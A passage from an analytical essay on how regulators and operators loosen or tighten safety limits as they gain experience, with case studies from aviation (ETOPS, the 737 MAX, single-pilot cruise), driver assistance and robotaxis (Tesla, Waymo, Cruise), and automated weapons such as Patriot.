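
The guidance says the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". Accounts of the earlier steps also differ. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, with systems causing four per ten million, and describes the target of one per ten million as a deliberate improvement. *Regulatory Article 1230*, from the British military's regulator, gives one technical crash per ten million hours as the historical rate. The two documents arrive at the same limit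 but differ on whether it kept the existing level of risk or required a lower one. A limit that everyone has to meet can evidently be useful without an exact justification.

No manufacturer can prove by flying that a design meets the limit. The 3/*n* rule for clean records would require about three billion flight hours without the failure, which would take a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate, relying mostly on duplicate equipment to meet the limit. The calculation depends on the assumption that the duplicates fail independently. If a computer fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two fail independently in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one failure in every thousand has a cause that disables both, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times over the limit.

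The accepted failure rate also depends on how engineers classify a failure. The limit of one in a billion hours applies only to failures they label "catastrophic". The limit is one in ten million hours for a "hazardous" failure and one in 100,000 hours for a "major" one, which the crew should be able to handle. Reclassifying a failure from catastrophic to major loosens its limit ten-thousandfold without changing the written rule.

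### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but if both fail it can only glide. From 1953, American rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, at their speed on one engine. This prevented them from taking the most direct routes across the Atlantic.

Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for. In 1985 the FAA began to let approved airlines fly twin-engine aircraft up to 120 minutes from an airport, under rules that became known as ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). In 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes. For 120 minutes, a type of aircraft and engine had to have a record of no more than about 0.05 in-flight engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, or one per 20,000 hours. For 180 minutes the figure was 0.02, or one per 50,000. An airline normally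 needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before it could apply for 180.

Simple arithmetic shows what this achieved. Let *r* be the chance that an engine shuts down in any one hour, and *D* the hours needed to reach an airport. The chance that either engine stops in a given hour is about 2*r*, and the chance that the other then stops on the way to the airport is about *rD*. The risk of losing both is therefore

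2*r* × *rD* = 2*r*²*D* per flight hour.

This comes to about 1 in 100 million at 120 minutes and the higher shutdown rate, and about 1 in 420 million at 180 minutes and the lower rate. The calculated risk fell by about three quarters even though the permitted distance grew by half. Both figures overstate the real risk because an aircraft spends only part of its flight at the greatest permitted distance from an airport.

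The formula also assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one, and the crew barely got it back to Miami. ETOPS rules are therefore meant to keep one mechanic from doing the same job on both engines before a flight.

This is a clear case of learning. The regulator loosened the limit in steps, named the evidence for each step in advance, and required better engines in return for more distance. This approach was harder to apply to a new aircraft with no record. In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service, based on a test programme that included 1,000 flights. European regulators limited it to 120 minutes until airlines had a year of experience with it. The 777's later record was excellent, but the European regulators arguably followed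 the original approach more closely.

Regulators have also lowered the limit. By 2018 some Boeing 787s were allowed to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. Then engineers found that vibration could crack blades in certain Rolls-Royce engines, and that running one engine at high thrust for hours, as a long diversion would require, made cracking more likely. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit for aircraft with those engines to 140 minutes. Airlines had to reroute flights at significant expense, even though no 787 had crashed. NASA, by contrast, had kept waiving its Shuttle launch constraint after a similar warning.

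### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People who supervise an automatic system can become worse at it once they have seen the system work reliably, because they check it less. This reduced checking is called automation complacency. Pilots and accident investigators had talked about it for years before Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured its effects in a 1993 paper, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*.

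In two experiments, 40 volunteers used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, volunteers steered with a joystick and managed the fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. For some people, the system caught a constant share of the faults, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

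Volunteers caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but 33% when its reliability was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so the volunteers with the constant system soon came to trust it. In the second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the faults regardless of how reliable the system was.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a system that always catches 88% of faults, backed by a person who catches a third of the rest, lets about 8% through. The changing system caught only 72% on average, but with a more alert person behind it, about 5% got through. A designer who improves the machine can't assume that the person will still catch the same share of the faults it misses.

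The result is still worrying, even though the volunteers were not airline pilots and their machine failed far more often than any real autopilot. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same effect in experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not eliminate it. The effect appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they likely would in a cockpit with one fewer crew member.

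The psychologist Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Someone with three jobs to do may divide their attention sensibly and still be looking elsewhere when a gauge goes wrong. To show complacency, he argued, an experimenter must work out how often a person should check the gauge and then show that they checked it less often. His criticism is fair, and it affects the remedy, because telling pilots to be more vigilant won't help much if they already use their attention well. Passengers are in the same danger either way, though, because the fault still goes unnoticed.

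### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the 2010s Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. To compete, Boeing could design a new aircraft or put larger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. As Barkett and colleagues describe, modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper, and it would spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. But the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

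At first MCAS was a minor feature for rare, steep manoeuvres. It needed signals from two kinds of sensor before it acted, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the need for a second kind of signal. MCAS now relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two of these sensors. If a pilot corrected the movement, the software could repeat it a few seconds later.

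Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail. MCAS was therefore exempt from the one-in-a-billion limit and the usual requirement for a second sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail movement alone, without the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a broken sensor would also cause. The pilots' manual also did not explain MCAS.

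The FAA might have caught this if it had examined the system closely. For decades it had allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work because it could never hire enough specialists. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Barkett and colleagues add that FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns. The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA still had the old figure of 0.6 degrees.

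On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat, switched off the tail motor and landed safely. They did not record the stall warning or their use of the switch in the aircraft's log. The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

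The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In the weeks after the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life of some 45 years. It let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX.

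Barkett and colleagues present the MAX as a case of normalization of deviance, in which each change to MCAS was judged acceptable, but this seems only partly right. The engineers Vaughan studied had watched damaged seals survive flight after flight, whereas no airline had flown the enlarged MCAS before the decisions that made it dangerous. Some of what happened also looks more like concealment. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

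Familiarity did more harm in the relationship between Boeing and the FAA. Decades of mostly successful cooperation on an aircraft both knew well had replaced independent checks. By the definitions used for the Shuttle, the growth in delegated work looks like drift, because Boeing's good record on earlier 737s was not evidence about software those aircraft lacked. The FAA's decision after the first crash was different, because the agency had estimated the danger and accepted it for a while.

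When the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, MCAS compared both sensors, acted only once per event and could no longer overpower the pilot. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in the same year. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025, after reviewing Boeing's production quality, the FAA let it issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

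### One pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers have since asked regulators about going from two pilots to one. *Single-pilot airline operations* describes the current two-pilot minimum for large commercial aircraft as an international rule that British law repeats. The record of smaller jets already flown by one pilot is not encouraging. For 40 years, the FAA exempted certain Citation business jets from their two-pilot requirement, and the exemption came to cover roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*. In exchange, the FAA required special training, which many training providers were not delivering. It withdrew the exemption in September 2026 after a review found "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions, as Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. Within a month,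 the head of the FAA was open to restoring single-pilot flying through a modification approval for the aircraft instead, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*.

The airliner proposal that got furthest in Europe was a more limited one, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise on a long flight while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a rulemaking task called *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* and commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots awake.

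Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety with one pilot at the controls instead of two "can currently not be demonstrated". One problem is noticing when the lone pilot falls ill. In one simulation study, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as good at detecting illness as a colleague is, especially if the pilot is confused but still conscious.

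Waking the other pilot doesn't solve the problem at once, because grogginess after sleep can last 35 minutes. In the simulator, pilots were supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes after waking, and most found this hard in an emergency. While one pilot rests, nobody checks the other's decisions. One participant chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot came back. Toilet breaks are also an obstacle, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them, and the planned periods of flying alone lasted up to two and a half.

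Some of the simulator evidence supported the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, though the second pilot was already awake and few crews took part. The manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so Rutten and colleagues could not judge how well those would work, and they counted this against the proposal. On the night before *Challenger*'s last flight, NASA had instead held a similar lack of information against the engineers who wanted to delay the launch.

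The pilots' federation IFALPA cited the finding in a paper to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, and argued that automation should support two pilots, not replace one. Pilots have jobs at stake, as they did in 1981. But supporters of two-pilot crews could then cite 14 years of such flights, and no airline has a similar record with one pilot in the cruise. Airlines probably could not build one without first exposing passengers to the risk.

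EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia reported that January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025). After the study, AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) noted that any further step would need more research and new cockpit technology. Work on that technology continues, and developers showed AI systems for the cockpit in Cologne in September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). But EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) lists the rulemaking task as on hold, and the task's title now refers to "smart cockpits" and no longer mentions smaller crews.

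## Driver assistance and driverless cars

American carmakers did not have to convince a regulator that driver assistance was safe before selling it, whereas EASA must be convinced that it is safe to leave one pilot alone during cruise before an airline can do so. Since the mid-2010s, American carmakers have sold drivers systems that steer, accelerate and brake. Since 2020, members of the public in Phoenix have been able to ride in taxis with nobody at the wheel.

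Familiarity with a driver-assistance system can make a car more dangerous, because the driver has to watch the system and take over when it errs, and may relax after getting used to it. A passenger in a driverless taxi can fall asleep without changing the odds of a crash, but familiarity can change how much risk passengers, neighbours and regulators are willing to accept.

### Drivers who have to keep watching

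Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lend people such cars for four weeks and film them driving.

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues gave ten volunteers a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. The longer they used it, the more likely they were to handle a phone or let go of the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had announced the results a year earlier and had to recalculate them after finding errors in the video coding. According to the correction in its article *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times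 as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from those ten drivers and added 19 more. In their analysis, a ratio of 17 compares Pilot Assist with driving by hand late in the month. The rise over time was smaller but still large, from 0.5% of the time to 6.2%. The drivers fell into three groups because the Volvos received two software updates during the research. The table gives the share of highway driving that each group spent on distractions such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

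| Drivers | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

At first, the 20 drivers in the top two rows were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, perhaps because they were monitoring a system that was new to them. Later they were more distracted with it. This looks like the automation complacency that Parasuraman measured in a flight simulator, but the data are very limited. For weeks three and four, the analysis covers about one hour of Pilot Assist for the top row and 36 minutes for the second.

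The nine drivers in the bottom row accounted for 26 hours, far more than all the others combined. They were distracted almost a third of the time from the beginning, and this did not increase. They drove more on highways than the others, and their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the others had heard more about its limits. If the training caused this, a 90-minute lesson can produce as much trust as weeks of use.

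*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 drivers new to Tesla's Autopilot over 12,161 miles with the system on. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver wasn't, it showed an icon and a flashing light, then beeped, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

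Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated reminders fell from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could keep their hands off the wheel before the beeping started. In the seconds around an initial reminder, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They also let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. Four drivers let the reminders escalate to a lockout, one of them 12 times. The driver already had a hand on the wheel in about half of the initial reminders, so many were false alarms of the kind people learn to dismiss.

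These drivers learned about the alarm, but not about how often Autopilot steers into trouble. Their own safe trips were too short to show this. By the 3/*n* rule, 900 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above one in 300 miles, while American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles.

Some regular users treat the car as if it drove itself. In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, 53% of people with General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable doing so, as did 42% with Autopilot and 12% with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Both the owners and the designs of these cars differ. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers used to a system that switches off when they steer are less willing to steer in a tricky situation. IIHS has also found little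 evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, so there is no clear safety benefit to make up for the lost attention.

### The Autopilot recall

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. AgriNews (2023) recounts that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, closed its investigation in 2017 without seeking a recall. NHTSA also reported that crashes serious enough to set off an airbag had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automatic steering. A research firm, Quality Control Systems, obtained the data and found in 2019 that most of the cars lacked complete mileage records, and that the crash rate had risen among those that had them. NHTSA therefore had new evidence when it chose leniency, as a regulator should if it is learning from experience, but that evidence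 was unreliable.

Teslas kept hitting emergency vehicles parked on highways, and NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an analysis of 956 crashes. Investigators excluded about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. At least 13 crashes killed someone. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

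On 12 December 2023, after NHTSA presented its findings, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored its warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), nearly 99% of the cars had the update by the end of 2025.

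It is less clear that the update works. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. With the cabin camera covered, testers could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. One of the fixes was off by default in cars already on the road, and Tesla had since altered the sensitivity of another. The number of crashes can't show whether the update helped without the distance the cars had driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry.

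### Tesla's cars without supervision

Tesla had meanwhile turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that also handles city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025 into 2.88 million cars with FSD, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights. Fourteen of those reports involved crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) stepped up a separate inquiry into crashes in which FSD had not warned drivers in time that its cameras had poor visibility.

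Investigations of Tesla have had mixed results. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of sudden braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). But that November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) reported further deaths in crashes where, according to federal filings, one of the two systems was engaged.

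While the FSD investigations were open, Tesla eased its demands on drivers. In December 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the newest version would let drivers text in some traffic, although nearly every state bans texting while driving. Tesla's argument that this is learning rests on its own statistics, which show fewer crashes with FSD. Those statistics compare fairly new cars under a driver's supervision with American driving in general, so they can't show that a supervising driver can safely look at a phone. Until Tesla publishes evidence of that, the change looks like drift.

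Tesla has also started removing human supervisors from its robotaxis. The service began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat, and Tesla started removing these employees the following January. On 3 September 2026 it put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day into how Tesla had decided that the car met federal safety standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the service could begin before the regulator had checked the car's compliance. In October NHTSA took up a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000 and lists no crashes.

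### How safe a driverless car has to be

People who never own a self-driving car will still have to share the road with them, so several researchers have asked what level of safety the public would accept. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and rated traffic risks on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". Some rated the risks of cars with human drivers, and others those of self-driving cars. For each kind of car, the researchers fitted a curve linking the stated risk to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the risks that equal shares accepted.

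Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to win the same acceptance. With 17.4 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, a rough world average, that means

17.4 / 5 ≈ 3.5 to 17.4 / 4 ≈ 4.4 deaths per 100,000.

People would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but half of them hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers cautioned that a single survey was not conclusive. Liu, Wang and Vincent later ran four studies in China and South Korea and also arrived at four to five times. In 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan suggested that this is partly because most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is merely safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

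Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, may already meet this demand to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo counted 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over more than 270 million miles, which makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe. In July 2026, IIHS put Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, which makes its cars about three times as safe. Only the first figure meets the demand, but the two may not count the same kinds of crash.

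Liu and colleagues had also asked about deaths, but Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been expected to cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. To show from deaths alone that its cars are four times as safe as human drivers, Waymo would need to drive roughly a billion miles without a death.

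### Fear of the cars and use of them

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In 2016, 75% said yes. The figure was 63% at the end of 2017 and 73% in spring 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. It was 55% in 2022, 68% in 2023, and 61% in early 2025.

Between the spring of 2023 and early 2025, Waymo's paid rides grew from about 10,000 a week to 200,000, while the share of respondents in AAA's surveys who feared self-driving cars fell by seven percentage points. That decline is smaller than the 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023, so it is hard to credit it to familiarity. Most respondents lived where there was no such service and had read about the cars but not ridden in them. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

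The rides show what passengers choose, but these passengers barely overlap with the people who stated their views in AAA's survey, because people who are afraid don't book a ride. Passengers also accept the risk voluntarily, unlike a cyclist in the next lane. Starr's old comparison of voluntary and involuntary risks suggests that the cyclist will demand much more safety.

### California's orders against Cruise and Waymo

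California approves driverless cars in stages, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. Regulators approved long flights by twin-engine planes in a similar way, but the aviation rules set a maximum rate of engine shutdowns, whereas California's permits did not set a maximum crash rate.

On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

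The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It judged the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety, because Cruise had not made clear that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The state had expanded the service in August 2023 because of Cruise's public record, but that record was a poor guide to how the company would behave after a serious crash.

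Three years later the DMV acted against Waymo although nobody had been hurt. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective steps. The order covers driverless testing and passenger service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026) and will stay in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

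Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered them. This was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

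The order is compatible with Waymo's 82%. That figure is an average over all of the company's driving, most of it on city streets, and Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. A good average is weak evidence of how the cars handle a freeway closure at speed, just as 24 Shuttle flights were weak evidence of how the Shuttle would handle a launch in the cold. The DMV treated the cars' presence among road workers as a near-disaster, and it restricted only the kind of driving in which the problem had appeared.

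### Whether regulators relaxed

Regulators allow much more driverless travel than they did in 2018, and most of California's expansion followed years of recorded mileage. Regulators have also become quicker to act on warnings. NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation, which followed a death, without a recall, but later secured a recall covering two million cars. California suspended Cruise after a severe injury and what it saw as concealment, and later restricted Waymo after incidents that injured nobody. California's two orders are weak evidence of a trend, especially since Waymo's was much narrower, but they don't suggest that the regulator had stopped noticing risks.

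NHTSA is also checking whether Waymo's earlier repairs worked. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars that had received a software fix meant to stop them from illegally passing school buses. According to CBT News, most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix.

Regulators have loosened their requirements most clearly in crash reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA had required companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In June 2025 it gave them five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and dropped the requirement for some less serious crashes with driver assistance. The agency wanted to cut needless paperwork, and too many trivial reports can indeed make the important ones harder to find. But the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, presented the wider package of changes as part of a race with China, and NHTSA did not base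 the change on any finding that the cars had become safer. When IIHS published its favourable result for Waymo a year later, it called for a better system for tracking the safety of driverless cars as they spread.

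## Automated weapons

Since about 1980, long before driverless taxis, warships have carried guns that can pick a target and fire without a person approving the shot. Armed forces keep most records of their automated weapons secret, so what outsiders know comes largely from inquiries into accidents. Outsiders can more easily check whether driverless cars are getting safer, because the police and insurers record car crashes.

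Familiarity is only one reason an army or a company might loosen its limits on automated weapons. War makes it riskier to do without them, and a valuable contract may require a company to drop its limits.

### Guns that fire by themselves

In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with low-flying missiles, and navies began to worry that a crew might have only seconds to stop such an attack. The US Navy responded with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service at the end of the 1970s. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that more than 850 had been built for over twenty states by 2017. In automatic mode, the gun finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British parliament, Watts writes that it can reportedly track six targets at once. Aegis, the radar and missile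 system on larger American warships, covers a much wider area and also has an automatic mode.

Navies accepted automatic fire for the narrow job of defending a ship against objects moving too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. The case for it is strong. In January 2024, a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about five seconds.

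Even this narrow job produced mistakes. In 1991, a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at decoy chaff that the battleship *Missouri* had released and hit the battleship. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Nobody died in either accident.

Automated weapons can be dangerous even when a person decides whether to fire. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending. The ship's large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to work it out from successive altitude readings. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces this accident, and later ones with the Patriot missile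 system, to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. This is an alternative to blaming the crews' familiarity with the systems, because a confusing display can mislead even a wary crew.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts that engineers took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where it is much easier to mistake a friendly aircraft for a target.

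Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews switched to automatic because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for them to manage each interception by hand. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down.

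After the war, the Army was very pleased with Patriot and kept relying on its automatic mode, though the evidence for doing so was poor. In 1992, Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's wartime engagements. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have been little evidence of how well the software recognised friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper that year warning of the dangers of relying on automation, to no effect. The Army then cut Patriot crews' training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers.

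During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on its radar. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado. Commanders wanted a second look before any further shot, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Like the Shuttle's leak test, this precaution created a new danger, because the system could now fire at a track as soon as a launcher was made ready. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare, but the first launcher available fired automatically. Its interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

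Hawley counts 11 Patriot missile engagements in that war, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a given flight had roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of being hit by a Patriot. A crew would have had to watch about 14,000 flights to have an even chance of seeing such an accident. The crew could spend the whole war seeing friendly aircraft pass safely and still know almost nothing about how often Patriot was wrong when it fired.

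Automation complacency was part of the problem, but the Army had also taught these crews to trust the machine without question. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised training that favoured "rote drills" over critical thinking. The board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't stopped the second shot. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

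After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and taught operators to question how the software classified a target. But it didn't make training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new software, the same kinds of mistake kept happening. American policy required "positive human control" throughout these years, but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley thought it often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console.

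Familiarity explains the period between the two wars well. The need to stop Scuds justified automatic fire in 1991, but the Army then came to trust automatic fire against aircraft too, because the war had seemed to go well. Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had predicted the trouble, though he found the Army investigators' conclusions consistent with the research. The software explanation can also be true, because unreliable software does more harm when crews have learned not to doubt it.

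### A standard set by practice

Bode and Watts think something similar has happened across the world's armed forces. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined several accidents in detail. At least 89 states operate air defences. As these systems have become faster, their operators have gone from controlling the weapons to supervising them. An operator may formally have to approve a shot, but with only seconds to decide, they can do little more than object.

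Bode and Watts argue that states treated a small human role in using these weapons as normal, and so established an unspoken norm that such a role is enough. On this view, decades of practice had already set a low standard, without open debate, when diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014. Bode and Watts want a treaty requiring operators to understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice.

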